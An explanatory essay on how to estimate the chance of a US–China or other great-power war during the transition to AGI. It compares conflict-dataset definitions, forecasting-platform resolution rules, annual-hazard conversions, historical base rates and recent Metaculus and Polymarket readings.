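# How likely is a great-power war during the transition to AGI? The estimates and what they are worth

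## What counts as a great-power war, and how is its probability stated?

A great-power war is direct fighting between the armed forces of two or more of the world's most powerful states. The two world wars are the standard examples. The strongest countries have not fought one another on that scale since 1945, though the Korean War may also count as a great-power war, depending on which countries were great powers in 1950. Forecasters, scholars and traders now estimate the probability of a new one. They focus mostly on the United States and China, which have the two largest economies and military budgets and are at odds over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims.

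Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. The country that builds it first might gain a large economic and military lead. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the worry that a government expecting its rival to pull decisively ahead may prefer to strike before the rival gains that lead. If so, the transition to AGI, meaning the years just before and after it arrives, would be more dangerous than ordinary years.

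It is hard to tell from the published estimates how much more dangerous the transition to AGI is, partly because they refer to very different events. A "war with China" can mean a battle that kills a thousand sailors or a war that kills ten million people.

### Who is a great power

There is no agreed list of great powers. 80,000 Hours counts the United States, China, Russia and India because it thinks their foreign policy could shape the very long term, and leaves out Japan, Brazil, Pakistan and the European states for practical reasons. Metaculus, a platform that keeps a scored record of its users' probability forecasts, has instead used the ten countries with the highest military spending, as measured by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI (2025) puts 2024 spending at $997 billion for the United States, about $314 billion for China and about $149 billion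 for Russia, with Germany and India next.

Using a ranking to define great powers avoids arguments about which countries qualify. It also widens the event considerably, since four countries make six possible pairs of enemies and ten make 45. A country can also rise in the ranking for reasons that have little to do with being a great power.

### How many deaths make a war

Research on war relies heavily on two datasets. One, the Correlates of War project, covers wars since 1816. It currently defines a war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months (Sarkees, *The COW Typology of War*). Only military deaths count, including those of soldiers who die later from wounds or from disease contracted in the war zone. A state counts as a participant if it commits 1,000 troops or suffers 100 deaths, according to Sarkees (2023),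 *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)*. Two states count as having fought each other only if each meets one of those thresholds in battles against the other, according to Correlates of War's *COW War Data, 1816*.

The second dataset comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden. UCDP defines an armed conflict as one with at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year, and a war as one with at least 1,000. These deaths include civilians killed in crossfire or bombardment.

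These differences could matter in a short war between the United States and China. If an exchange of missiles killed 700 sailors and 400 civilians in a port city, UCDP would classify it as a war and the Correlates of War would not. If instead 600 soldiers died in December and 600 more in January, only the Correlates of War would classify it as a war, because it measures years from the start of the fighting, while UCDP uses calendar years.

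UCDP also treats the governments that first stated the dispute as the primary parties to a conflict. A state that sends troops to help one of them is a secondary party and does not have to meet a minimum number of deaths. UCDP might therefore record a war in which American forces came to Taiwan's aid as a conflict between China and Taiwan, with the United States as a secondary party.

The death counts are also uncertain. Sarkees notes that one source may report two or three times as many deaths as another for the same war, and that governments have reasons to hide or inflate losses. When only the combined number of dead and wounded is known, the project's coders assume three wounded for each person killed.

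Forecasting platforms borrow from these datasets when they write resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a question resolves as yes or no. The main Metaculus question on a US–China war uses a threshold of 1,000 battle deaths within a calendar year, which 80,000 Hours calls the Correlates of War standard, although the calendar year is UCDP's period.

Other questions have a much lower threshold. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked a team of Metaculus's most accurate forecasters how likely it was that, before 2028, Chinese troops would enter another country's territory, or cross a line of control in contested territory, and fight there with five or more deaths. The forecasters put the probability at 27%. Even a rule this specific can be hard to apply to past events. When the forecasters looked for past cases to start from, they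 considered the 2020 clash in the Galwan Valley, where at least 20 Indian soldiers died. They could not tell whether it qualified, because public information did not establish exactly where the fighting took place or whether China had crossed the line.

### From blockade to world war

Arguments about China often conflate events that are several steps apart. The mildest is a blockade of Taiwan. On Polymarket, a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Its blockade contract requires China to restrict foreign commercial traffic to the island's main ports or airports by force or the threat of force, according to Benzinga's *Will China Attack Taiwan In 2026?* (2025). Orrery's *Will China blockade Taiwan by June 30?* reproduces the contract's wording, which sets the threshold at the point where "most foreign commercial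 access is denied", so military drills that let ships through don't count. Polymarket's *Will China blockade Taiwan by June 30?* also excludes sanctions, the seizure of a single ship and incidents that involve only the outlying islets. The contract can resolve to yes without any deaths or US involvement.

The next step is an invasion, which prediction markets define very differently. Polymarket's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?* resolves yes if China launches an offensive meant to take "any portion" of Taiwan's territory, including inhabited islands, however few people die. A landing on Kinmen, a small group of islands that Taiwan governs and that some forecasters in the study by Wehsener and colleagues thought vulnerable, would count. Manifold's play-money market *Will China invade Taiwan before 2027* requires a "large-scale, sustained military operation", which a quick seizure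 of Kinmen might not be.

The United States deliberately does not say whether it would then intervene, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. Beck, a forecaster who wrote a prize-winning essay on nuclear war between the United States and China, doubts that ending the policy would help, because a firm promise to intervene might tempt Taiwan into provocations and a firm refusal might tempt China to invade. If China attacked and the United States stayed out, the war would be terrible but would not count as a great-power war under most definitions.

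A direct US–China war means that American and Chinese forces fight each other, but not every exchange of fire is a war. Polymarket's *US x China Military clash before 2027?* covers any use of force between the two militaries, including their coast guards. Deliberate ramming counts if it sinks a warship or tears a hole in its hull, but scrapes, dents and warning shots do not count. A qualifying clash might end the same afternoon.

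The fighting could also spread to other powers and regions, for example if Russia attacked in Europe while American forces were busy in the Pacific. The closest scholarly category to such a multi-front war is the political scientist Jack Levy's "general war", which 80,000 Hours cites. A general war must involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and cause more than 1,000 battle deaths per million people.

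Forecasters usually define a world war as Metaculus does in *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*. The countries involved must hold more than 30% of world output or more than half of world population, and at least 10 million people must die. A country counts as involved once it has suffered or directly caused 1,000 deaths in combat, according to the fine print that Manifold's *When will World War Three start* copies from Metaculus. The United States and China probably pass the 30% test by themselves, so whether a war between them counts would depend mainly on whether 10 million people die.

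Nuclear use has no fixed place in this sequence, because a single weapon could go off in a war between smaller countries or early in a limited war between large ones. Metaculus has one question on a single detonation in war and another on "global thermonuclear war", which requires either three countries to detonate at least ten warheads each outside their own territory, or two countries to detonate at least fifty each. 80,000 Hours reports that in March 2023 users gave a 31% chance to the single detonation by 2050 and 11% to the thermonuclear war by 2070, even though the second deadline is twenty years later.

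### The question that resolved in April 2024

A definition can settle the answer on its own, as happened with Metaculus question 4441, *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* Barnett (2020) asked forecasters for the date when any two of SIPRI's top ten military spenders would be at war, as shown by a formal declaration, occupied territory together with at least 250 casualties, or media descriptions of the two countries as "at war". By the Correlates of War rule of thumb, 250 casualties means about 60 deaths.

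In March 2023 the median forecast was 2048, with a one-in-four chance of a date before 2031. The community's date later moved earlier, to July 2035. Metaculus resolved the question on 21 April 2024.

No war between major powers broke out that month, but the list of top spenders changed when SIPRI (2024) published its figures for 2023 in April. Russia was already in the top ten and had been fighting in Ukraine since February 2022, occupying territory and taking casualties far beyond 250. The only remaining condition was that Ukraine also rank in the top ten, and SIPRI ranks it eighth for 2024. Ukraine's entry into the top ten, on the 2023 figures, was almost certainly the trigger. This is an inference from the rule and the timing, but no other pair of top-ten spenders fits.

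So the war itself made one of the countries fighting it a great power under Barnett's rule. A country fighting for its survival against a top-ten military spender will spend heavily on its army, and if it lasts long enough it may join the top ten itself. The rule didn't exclude such cases, and few forecasters probably had them in mind when they entered dates in the 2030s and 2040s. Their error is therefore weak evidence about how well they can foresee a war between, say, the United States and China.

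A new question fixed this by identifying great powers by economic output, population or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. In October 2024 its median forecast was March 2042. Metaculus also had a companion question by ForkLeaf, *Will the next "Great Power" war be a nuclear war?*, to which 31 forecasters had given a 23% probability. It was annulled, so it resolved neither yes nor no.

Question 4441 had misled people well before it resolved. In *War between the US and China*, a 2022 essay on the shortage of China analysts, Schneider and Pradyu first wrote that Metaculus gave 50/50 odds of a US–China war by 2050. A commenter named Stephen pointed out that the figure came from this question, which also covered Russia, Germany, India, Japan and the other great powers. The specific question on a US–China war before 2035 stood at 16%. Schneider and Pradyu corrected the line, and their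 50/50 now refers to a US–China conflict with more than 100 deaths.

### Annual hazard

A forecast for 2027 and a forecast for 2050 cannot be compared as they stand. The usual remedy is to turn each into an annual hazard, the chance of the event per year given that it has not happened yet:

h = −ln(1 − p)/t

Here p is the forecast probability of a war by the deadline, t is the number of years left and ln is the natural logarithm. If the hazard h is constant, the chance of getting through t years without a war is e^(−ht). That chance is also 1 − p, and solving e^(−ht) = 1 − p for h gives the formula.

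*Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021) stood at 15% in mid-November 2025, with 575 forecasters. Its deadline of 1 January 2035 was then 9.13 years away. The chance of no war is 0.85, so the annual rate is −ln(0.85) / 9.13 = 0.1625 / 9.13 = 0.0178, or about 1.8% a year. Dividing 15% by 9.13 gives 1.6%, which is a little low because war can break out in a given year only if peace has lasted until then. The error grows with the probability.

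The conversion also guards against seeing a trend where there is none. Beck reported that the community forecast for a US–China war by 2035 was 22% in December 2021. By November 2025 it had fallen to 15%, but the annual hazard had only gone from 1.9% to 1.8%. The forecast fell mostly because four years had passed without a war, leaving less time before 2035.

The effect of the threshold is easier to see once the deadlines are set aside. The Metaculus question *Will armed conflicts between the United States and the People's Republic* has a threshold of 100 deaths before 2050, and users gave it a 44.5% probability in January 2025. The table compares this with the 1,000-death question and two lower thresholds.

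| US–China event | Source | Date of forecast | Deadline (start of year) | Probability | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly clash with gunfire or explosives | Beck | December 2021 | 2024 | 8% | 4.0% |
| Air or sea incident with military casualties | Wehsener and colleagues | September 2022 | 2028 | 19% | 4.0% |
| Conflict with at least 100 deaths | Metaculus | January 2025 | 2050 | 44.5% | 2.4% |
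| War with 1,000 battle deaths in a year | MetaculusOutlooks and TomL | November 2025 | 2035 | 15% | 1.8% |

Different groups of people made these forecasts in different years, so the ordering is more trustworthy than the sizes of the gaps. The ordering is what one would expect, but the raw percentages don't show it, because the deadly clash, at 8%, looks like the least likely of the four.

People sometimes get this arithmetic wrong. 80,000 Hours gives a 45% chance of a major great-power war over 77 years and says this means 22% by 2050 if the risk is constant, but the formula gives about 19%.

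The weak point is the assumption that the hazard is constant. In December 2021 Metaculus users gave a 39% chance of a deadly clash between China and India within about two years. Beck calculated that the same rate would imply a chance of more than 90% within ten years. He thought it more likely that the forecasters saw a temporary period of high tension. A hazard calculated from a single deadline is an average over the whole period, so it doesn't show whether the risk is higher in some years than in others. The 15% forecast fits a steady 1.8% a year, but it fits equally well with 1% a year until the end of 2031 and 3.4% a year for the three years after that. Anyone who expects AGI to arrive in the early 2030s and to be destabilising expects something like the second pattern.

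### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if something else happens. Metaculus presents these in pairs, one for the case where the condition holds and one for the case where it does not. One pair, in Aldred's *US-China war before 2035?*, had a condition about American sea-launched cruise missiles by 2030. Six forecasters put the chance of war at 10% if the condition held and 4% if it did not. Once the condition was met, Metaculus annulled the question for the other case. Only one forecast in any such pair can be checked against an outcome, so nobody can directly check the difference between the two.

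These forecasts can be partly checked before the outcome is known. The overall chance of war must lie between the two conditional chances, because it is their average, weighted by how likely the condition is. In a second pair of questions, from Aldred (2024), the condition was a statement by the United States that it would use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan. The 22 forecasters put the chance of war at about 5% either way, which implies an overall chance of about 5%. The forecast on the main question was 17% in June 2023 and 15% in November 2025, outside the range of both pairs. Evidently, the few people who answer the conditional questions either are a different group from those who answer the main one or take less care.

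Even a coherent pair of conditional forecasts would not show that the condition affects the chance of war. If war is more likely in worlds where the United States fields a new missile, the missile may have provoked China, or bad relations may have led to both the missile and the war. The same problem applies to "war given fast AI progress". The marginal contribution of AI is the difference that a given course of AI progress makes to the chance of war. Estimating it requires comparing worlds that are alike in other respects, which forecasters don't have to do when they fill in a conditional pair.

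### When the transition begins and ends

"During the transition to AGI" is also a condition, and it is poorly defined. There is no agreed start, which could be the first model that does a researcher's job, the moment when governments begin to plan around AGI, or a date already past. The end is also unclear, because forecasting questions define AGI in different ways and because a shift in power might take years to work through after the technology exists. The probability depends heavily on the length of the transition. At a steady 1.8% a year, the chance of war is 9% over five years and 23% over fifteen, before counting any risk that AI adds.

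Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* at least specifies an end point, though its date depends on when AGI arrives. In November 2024, 36 forecasters put the probability at 10%, which works out at about 0.9% a year if AGI arrives at the end of 2030, or 0.4% if it arrives at the end of 2045. War could also delay AGI by years if it broke out in Taiwan, where factories make most of the advanced chips that AI runs on. A forecaster who assumes that AGI comes early has therefore already ruled out some of the scenarios in which war came first.

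A forecasting question can define the event by its motive, which ties it to AI without needing a date for AGI. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* copies a Metaculus question that resolves yes if, before 2030, a state commits an act of aggression against another explicitly because of the target's real or supposed advances in AI. A threat alone is enough for a yes, so a high probability wouldn't necessarily mean that fighting is likely.

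## What does the history of great-power war suggest on its own?

The historical record gives an estimate that does not depend on anyone's view of Taiwan or AI. Dividing the number of past great-power wars by the number of years in the period gives a base rate. If the future is similar to the past, the chance of a great-power war in the next ten years is between about 9% and 26%. The result depends mostly on which wars are counted, when the count starts, and whether the risk is assumed to have fallen after 1945.

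### Clare's calculation

In his 80,000 Hours profile, Stephen Clare starts from an average of about two great-power wars a century over the past 500 years. He converts this into a 2% chance of war each year, independent of other years (a binomial model). The chance of n years without a war is then 0.98^n, which gives 21% for the 77 years from 1945 to 2022 and 19% for the 81 years to 2026. If the annual risk did not change in 1945, a peace this long took some luck, but not an extraordinary amount.

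Clare weighs this constant-risk hypothesis against a "durable peace" hypothesis, on which nuclear weapons, trade or other postwar changes cut the risk by 80%, to 0.4% a year. Leaving aside the length of the peace itself, he gave 65% to constant risk and 35% to durable peace. He then updated on the 77 quiet years, which had a 21% chance under constant risk and a 73% chance under durable peace:

- constant risk: 0.65 × 0.21 = 0.137
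- durable peace: 0.35 × 0.73 = 0.257

Dividing each by their sum gives credences of about 35% for constant risk and 65% for durable peace, reversing the original ones. Over the 77 years to 2100, constant risk implies a 79% chance of war, and durable peace implies a 27% chance. Averaging these, weighted by the new credences, gives a 45% chance of war.

Clare tested his starting credences. Putting 80% on constant risk raises the estimate to 55%, and putting 40% on it lowers the estimate to 35%. The estimate depends more on the assumption, which the calculation does not test, that postwar changes cut the risk by 80%. If they only halved the risk, the same calculation gives 65%, and if they cut it by 95%, it gives 29%.

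Clare's figure of two wars a century also counts much larger wars than the kind he forecasts. It comes from lists of "general wars", which involve at least two-thirds of the great powers. His forecast in the profile is for a war with 1,000 battle deaths in a year and the United States, China, Russia or India on each side. The Crimean War and the Franco-Prussian War had great powers on both sides, but too few to be general wars. Including such wars would raise the starting rate above 2% a year. It would also make the peace since 1945 harder to explain by luck, because at 4% a year the chance of 81 years without such a war is only 4%.

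### How bad the war might be

Most wars are small, but a few are enormous. The 95 wars between states in the Correlates of War data had a median of 8,000 battle deaths, according to 80,000 Hours, while World War II had almost 17 million. To estimate the chance of an enormous war, Clare used a curve that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to these death tolls in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). On that curve, any new war between states has about a 1-in-200 chance of killing 30 million soldiers, roughly twice the toll of World War II. It has at least a 3-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people, and Clare doubled that chance because wars also kill civilians.

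Wars between states have started about once every two years. If the risk stays constant, about 38 more will start by 2100, compared with about eight if peace is durable. Combining these two assumptions, Clare estimates roughly a 10% chance of a war at least as deadly as World War II by 2100, about 8% for one twice as deadly, and about 1% for one that kills everyone.

The last figure deserves little weight. An extinction-level war would be more than a hundred times larger than any in the data, so the estimate depends entirely on the curve's shape beyond the range of the observations. In the later profile, Clare considers a similar figure, 1.5% over a century, and finds it too high because the logistics would be extremely complex and leaders would have very strong reasons to stop.

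There is better evidence that a war on the scale of World War II is possible. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, examined yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and found that large wars mostly become large by escalating. Each further year of fighting carries about a 10% risk that the yearly death toll will roughly double and a 1% risk that it will grow at least tenfold. Very large civil wars tend to wind down, but wars between states showed no such tendency. This last finding is tentative because only 18 wars between states lasted long enough to analyze.

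### Laplace's rule and the Korean War

A simpler method ignores the earlier centuries and uses only the record since 1945. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of an event in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of trials so far and s is the number in which the event happened. With no great-power wars in 81 years, the chance for next year is 1/83, or 1.2%. For a whole decade, each peaceful year joins the record before the next one begins, so the chance of ten in a row is

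82/83 × 83/84 × ... × 91/92 = 82/92

That is 89%, which leaves an 11% chance of war.

Counting the Korean War as a great-power war nearly doubles the chance of war over ten years, to 21%. The chance for next year becomes 2/83, and the chance of ten peaceful years becomes (81 × 82)/(91 × 92), or 79%.

The Korean War belongs in the count for a forecast of direct US–China war, since Chinese troops entered it in October 1950 and fought American forces until the armistice of 1953, and thousands died. Whether it was a great-power war is debatable, because China was then poor, barely out of a civil war and without nuclear weapons. The 21% figure works out at 2.3% a year, slightly above the 1.8% implied by the Metaculus forecast of November 2025.

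The table compares these results with a longer count and with Clare's model, run forward to the end of 2026.

| Method | Chance of a great-power war in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Clare's two hypotheses, updated to 2026 | 9% |
| Laplace, no wars since 1945 | 11% |
| Constant 2% a year | 18% |
| Laplace since 1901, counting the two world wars | 20% |
| Laplace since 1945, counting Korea | 21% |
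| Laplace since 1901, counting the world wars and Korea | 26% |

Laplace's rule starts from the odd assumption that every annual rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Because the record contains so few wars, this assumption pushes the estimates up. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative, gives about 6% instead of 11% if we count no great-power wars since 1945.

### Has war become less likely?

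The constant 2% a year and the two counts since 1901 depend on the assumption that the years before 1945 are still a guide to the risk of great-power war. Scholars have argued about whether that is true, especially since the psychologist Steven Pinker published *The Better Angels of Our Nature* in 2011.

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to the risk analyst Nassim Taleb, Pinker treats the "Long Peace" as a fact about the past, namely that wars between great powers and between developed countries have fallen almost to zero since 1945. He doubts that this was luck, because countries also cut conscription, spent a smaller share of their income on their armies and almost stopped conquering territory. He doesn't claim that major war is impossible, and he accepts that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become worse. Some of his evidence is weaker now that Russia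 has annexed parts of Ukraine.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, looked for a decline in war across 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average. If they arrive at random at that rate, there is about a 52% chance of going sixty years without one, so a gap of that length is not evidence that the rate has changed. For the period since 1500, when records are better, Cirillo and Taleb found that large conflicts were consistent with a constant rate.

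Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, used the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War data. To simulate many alternative histories, he kept the date of each war but drew its death toll at random from the whole record. In the actual record, only five wars that began between 1940 and 2003 killed more than about 26,600 soldiers. Of the simulated histories, 62% contained a period at least as long with as few or fewer wars of that size. By his estimate, the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before he could distinguish it from luck with this test.

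A test that needs more than 160 years to detect a change cannot rule one out. Clauset accepts this but concludes that any change cannot have been dramatic. That may be true of wars in general, but it doesn't follow for wars between great powers. At two a century, these make up about 4% of all wars between states, so they could have become five times rarer with little effect on his data.

Braumoeller used a different measure and also found no lasting decline. He divided the number of clashes in which both sides used force by the number of pairs of countries that were near enough or powerful enough to fight. This rate was higher during the Cold War than in any other period since the early nineteenth century except the world wars, and it did not fall until around 2000.

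Other researchers did find a change, often in the same data. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modelled the full range of battle deaths, whereas earlier work had concentrated on the largest wars, and found that the most likely turning point was 1950. The date is uncertain, since *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) also gives 1950 but finds 1939 and 1965 plausible. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) allowed for any number of turning points and found two in the raw Correlates of War data, just before World War I and just after World War II.

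These two dates suggest that the period of the world wars was the exception, and Clauset's counts fit this. Nine of his large wars began in the 91 years before 1914, or one every ten years on average. Ten began between 1914 and 1939. After that, one began every 13 years on average, slightly less often than before 1914.

But the nineteenth century probably looks too peaceful in these data. According to Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel's *After the Hemoclysm*, the Correlates of War list of wars between states includes early wars only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it omits the Opium Wars. It also starts just after Napoleon's defeat. *After the Hemoclysm* instead uses Project Mars, a dataset of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, and finds that new wars became much rarer after 1950.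 This is good evidence that conventional war in general declined, but weaker evidence about great powers, because many of the added wars were colonial or civil, and the end of colonial conquest would have reduced their number anyway.

Some of the disagreement is about whether to divide deaths by world population, which measures the risk to an average person. Spagat and colleagues report that *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found at least a 66% probability that this risk fell after 1947. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that dividing by it almost guarantees a decline. Dividing by population also implies that a larger population in Canada should make a war in Yemen deadlier. This dispute is about the size of wars, so it has little bearing on how often they start.

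Together, the studies make some decline since 1950 more likely than not, which roughly matches Clare's 65%. They don't measure how far the risk of great-power war has fallen, and his answer is most sensitive to that number. Long periods of peace also encouraged people before the world wars. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, quotes a Victorian writer who thought that wars had long been getting rarer, and who noted that nearly forty years of peace had only recently ended.

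### Allison's power transitions

An average over all great powers may be the wrong base rate for the United States and China, because China has been catching up. In *Destined for War* (2017), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison lists sixteen cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war. He calls the danger Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who attributed the Peloponnesian War to Sparta's fear of a rising Athens.

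Twelve out of sixteen is a rate of 75% per transition. That corresponds to an annual hazard of about 4.6% if a transition lasts thirty years, and about 2.8% if it lasts fifty.

Critics object mainly to how Allison chose the cases. Historians closely study the rivalries that led to great wars, but may overlook transitions that passed peacefully. For example, Allison's list omits China's economy overtaking Japan's in about 2010, which happened without a war. If Allison missed sixteen peaceful transitions, the true rate would be 12 out of 32, or 38%. Some of the wars also fit the theory badly. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 with a far smaller economy and no prospect of overtaking it. Clare thinks Allison greatly overestimates the share of transitions that end in war.

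All twelve wars also began before any country had nuclear weapons. The list has only two later cases, the Cold War and the rise of Germany within Europe since 1990, and neither led to war. Applying Laplace's rule to those two gives a 25% chance of war per transition, but two cases are weak evidence, and in the German case the rivals were allies.

### What base rates cannot settle

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to think that the old rate no longer applies, since they make a great-power war far more destructive for whoever starts it. Nuclear powers can still go to war, as India and Pakistan did on a limited scale in 1999. A count of wars also leaves out near misses. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Both sides sent up fighters, and the American ones carried nuclear weapons, according to 80,000 Hours. Whether to put the Cold War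 risk well above what a record of zero wars suggests depends on whether one thinks such incidents could easily have led to war or that leaders step back when the danger becomes obvious.

The Korean War raises a similar problem. Spagat and colleagues argue that it helped make the world safer by showing both sides how much they could lose by trying to overturn the status quo by force, and by introducing them to the idea of limited war. If so, the war partly caused the later peace, and counting it as evidence of continuing danger overstates the risk.

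Great-power wars are so rare that another decade without one would barely change the estimates. Under Clare's model, ten years without such a war after 2026 would lower his credence in constant risk from 33% to about 30%.

It is unclear whether the historical base rate applies to a period of fast AI progress. Clauset finds it remarkable that the rate of war seems so stable across two centuries that transformed population, trade, technology and the way armies fight. On that evidence, a new technology is not enough reason to abandon the base rate. But a stable average can include very dangerous decades, and large wars were almost five times as frequent from 1914 to 1939 as afterwards. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* found that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law, which means more bursts of fighting and more very long lulls than a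 constant annual risk would produce.

The transition to AGI might last only five or ten years. A base rate drawn from centuries gives a starting estimate for those years, but it cannot show whether they will be typical or more like the years before 1914. The closest historical comparison is with other periods when relative power shifted quickly, and Allison's sixteen cases are the best-known list of these.

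## What do forecasting platforms and prediction markets say?

Forecasters and traders can consider facts that a count of past wars leaves out, such as who governs in Beijing and how many landing ships China has built. The best-known estimate is from Metaculus, whose users in November 2025 gave a 15% chance of a US–China war before 2035. They thought a full-scale Chinese invasion of Taiwan was more than twice as likely. Polymarket traders bet mostly on the next year or so, and there are good reasons to think their prices exaggerate the chance of unlikely events.

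### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Anyone can enter a probability on Metaculus and change it at any time. The platform publishes a weighted median of users' latest forecasts, called the community prediction. Newer forecasts count for more, with the nth-oldest weighted in proportion to e^√n. With 575 forecasts, the newest 31 or so carry half the total weight, so the published figure can move after a few dozen people update. Because the figure is a median, a forecast of 90% raises it no more than a forecast of 40% does, as long as both are above it.

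Once a question resolves, Metaculus scores its users with a logarithmic rule. The baseline score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Here p is the probability the user gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and complete certainty in the right answer scores 100. Suppose a user believes that the chance of war is 15%. Entering 15% earns 77 points if there is no war and loses 174 if there is, for an expected score of 39. Entering 5% instead earns 93 points if there is no war and loses 332 if there is, which lowers the expected score to 29. Users' expected scores are highest when they enter the probability they believe.

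Metaculus averages these points over the life of a question, which rewards people for forecasting early and keeping their forecasts up to date. The part of Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) with a deadline of 1 January 2025 resolved no. The community earned 90.6 points on it, about what a steady forecast of 6% would have earned. The incentive is weaker for a question with a deadline in 2035. Users will wait another eight years for their score unless war comes first, and they have no money at stake.

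### Selected forecasters

Some organisations choose their forecasters instead of letting anyone take part. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of a research project for the US intelligence agencies, employs superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in scored forecasting tournaments. Samotsvety is a small team whose members did very well in such tournaments. Sentinel, which shares some members with Samotsvety, watches the news for signs of a coming global catastrophe and estimates probabilities for what it finds.

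Public estimates of a US–China war from these teams are scarce, partly because Good Judgment sells many of its forecasts to clients. *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger's essay on the dangers of an invasion of Taiwan, mentions the closest forecast from Sentinel. Sentinel's forecasters thought that a conflict between India and Pakistan with at least 1,000 deaths would have about a 1% chance of turning nuclear. That forecast assumes a war has already begun, so it doesn't help estimate how likely one is.

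The American think tank RAND runs the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which is closer to Metaculus. The initiative collects crowd forecasts on policy questions, and its *Forecasted Questions* shows each user's forecast beside the consensus. In December 2025 one user had put 85% on scientists creating a synthetic cell by 2035, while the consensus was 10%. Seeing such a gap may lead a user to correct a mistake, but it also tempts people to copy the crowd, which adds no information.

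Analysts at Janes, a defence intelligence company, use a small group of specialists to make estimates. After China's military exercises of April 2025, they estimated a 7% chance of a large-scale invasion of Taiwan in the following six to twelve months.

### How a bet becomes a probability

People on Polymarket bet on events by trading contracts. Horvitz (2026) explains in *Can prediction markets create the future they predict?* that a contract pays $1 if its buyer is right and nothing otherwise, and that people can trade it until it settles. Someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance expects to gain by buying "yes" at 12 cents, and someone who thinks it has a 5% chance expects to gain by buying "no" at 88 cents. Their trades push the price towards a level where neither expects to gain by trading further. In an ideal market, that price is a fair summary of what the traders know.

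The percentage that Polymarket displays is usually the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, which can be far apart in a quiet market. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* displayed a 7% chance for one range of valuations. Buying "yes" cost 11.1 cents and buying "no" cost 96.8 cents, which is the same as selling "yes" at 3.2 cents. A trader who believed the probability was between 3.2% and 11.1% had no reason to trade, so the 7% could have been wrong by about four points in either direction without anyone being able to profit.

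Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, has no market on war. Kalshi's *Prohibited Markets* cites a rule of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) that bars registered exchanges from listing contracts on war, terrorism and assassination. Levine (2026), in *War Markets Have Some Bugs*, wonders how seriously anyone takes that rule, since it also covers gaming and the exchanges now deal mostly in sports bets. On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a revised rule. It lets the agency block a contract on war or another listed activity during a 90-day review if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). The revised rule takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026).

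Polymarket's war contracts trade on its offshore site, outside the CFTC's oversight, and the company directs American customers to a separate US site. In mid-2026 the forecasting company Quotient reviewed all 879 active geopolitics markets on Polymarket for *Which markets survive the CFTC's new rule?* (2026). Their trading volume totaled $633 million, including about $125 million on whether a strike would happen or a war would start. But the ban keeps away many American professionals, who are among the people best placed to correct a wrong price.

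### The newest readings

These estimates cover different events. Metaculus counts an invasion of Taiwan as full-scale if China deploys at least 1,000 military personnel there to bring the main island under its rule, or if the Associated Press and the *New York Times* both report a full-scale invasion. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* resolves the same way as the Metaculus question. Polymarket's contract sets a lower threshold for an invasion.

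Three of the estimates run only to the end of 2026, now less than four weeks away. Two are Polymarket contracts, one on an attack on Taiwan and one on a US–China military clash. The third is Metaculus' *Will there be active warfare between the United States and China* (2020), which closes on 30 December. Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022) covers American intervention. Its forecast was 65% in October 2024, when it had 1,260 forecasters, and 62% when McGuire and Ottinger used it in 2025.

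| Event | Deadline (start of year) | Source | Date of reading | Forecasters or money | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China war with 1,000 battle deaths in a year | 2035 | MetaculusOutlooks and TomL | November 2025 | 575 forecasters | 15% |
| Active US–China warfare | 2027 | Metaculus | November 2025 | 294 forecasters | 2.5% |
| US–China military clash | 2027 | Polymarket | May 2026 | $113,000 traded | 7% |
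| Nuclear conflict between any of the US, China and Taiwan | 2035 | Metaculus | November 2025 | 28 forecasters | 1.5% |
| Full-scale invasion of Taiwan | 2035 | Metaculus | July 2025 | about 800 forecasters | 41% |
| Full-scale invasion of Taiwan | 2030 | Manifold | May 2026 | 938 traders, play money | 32% |
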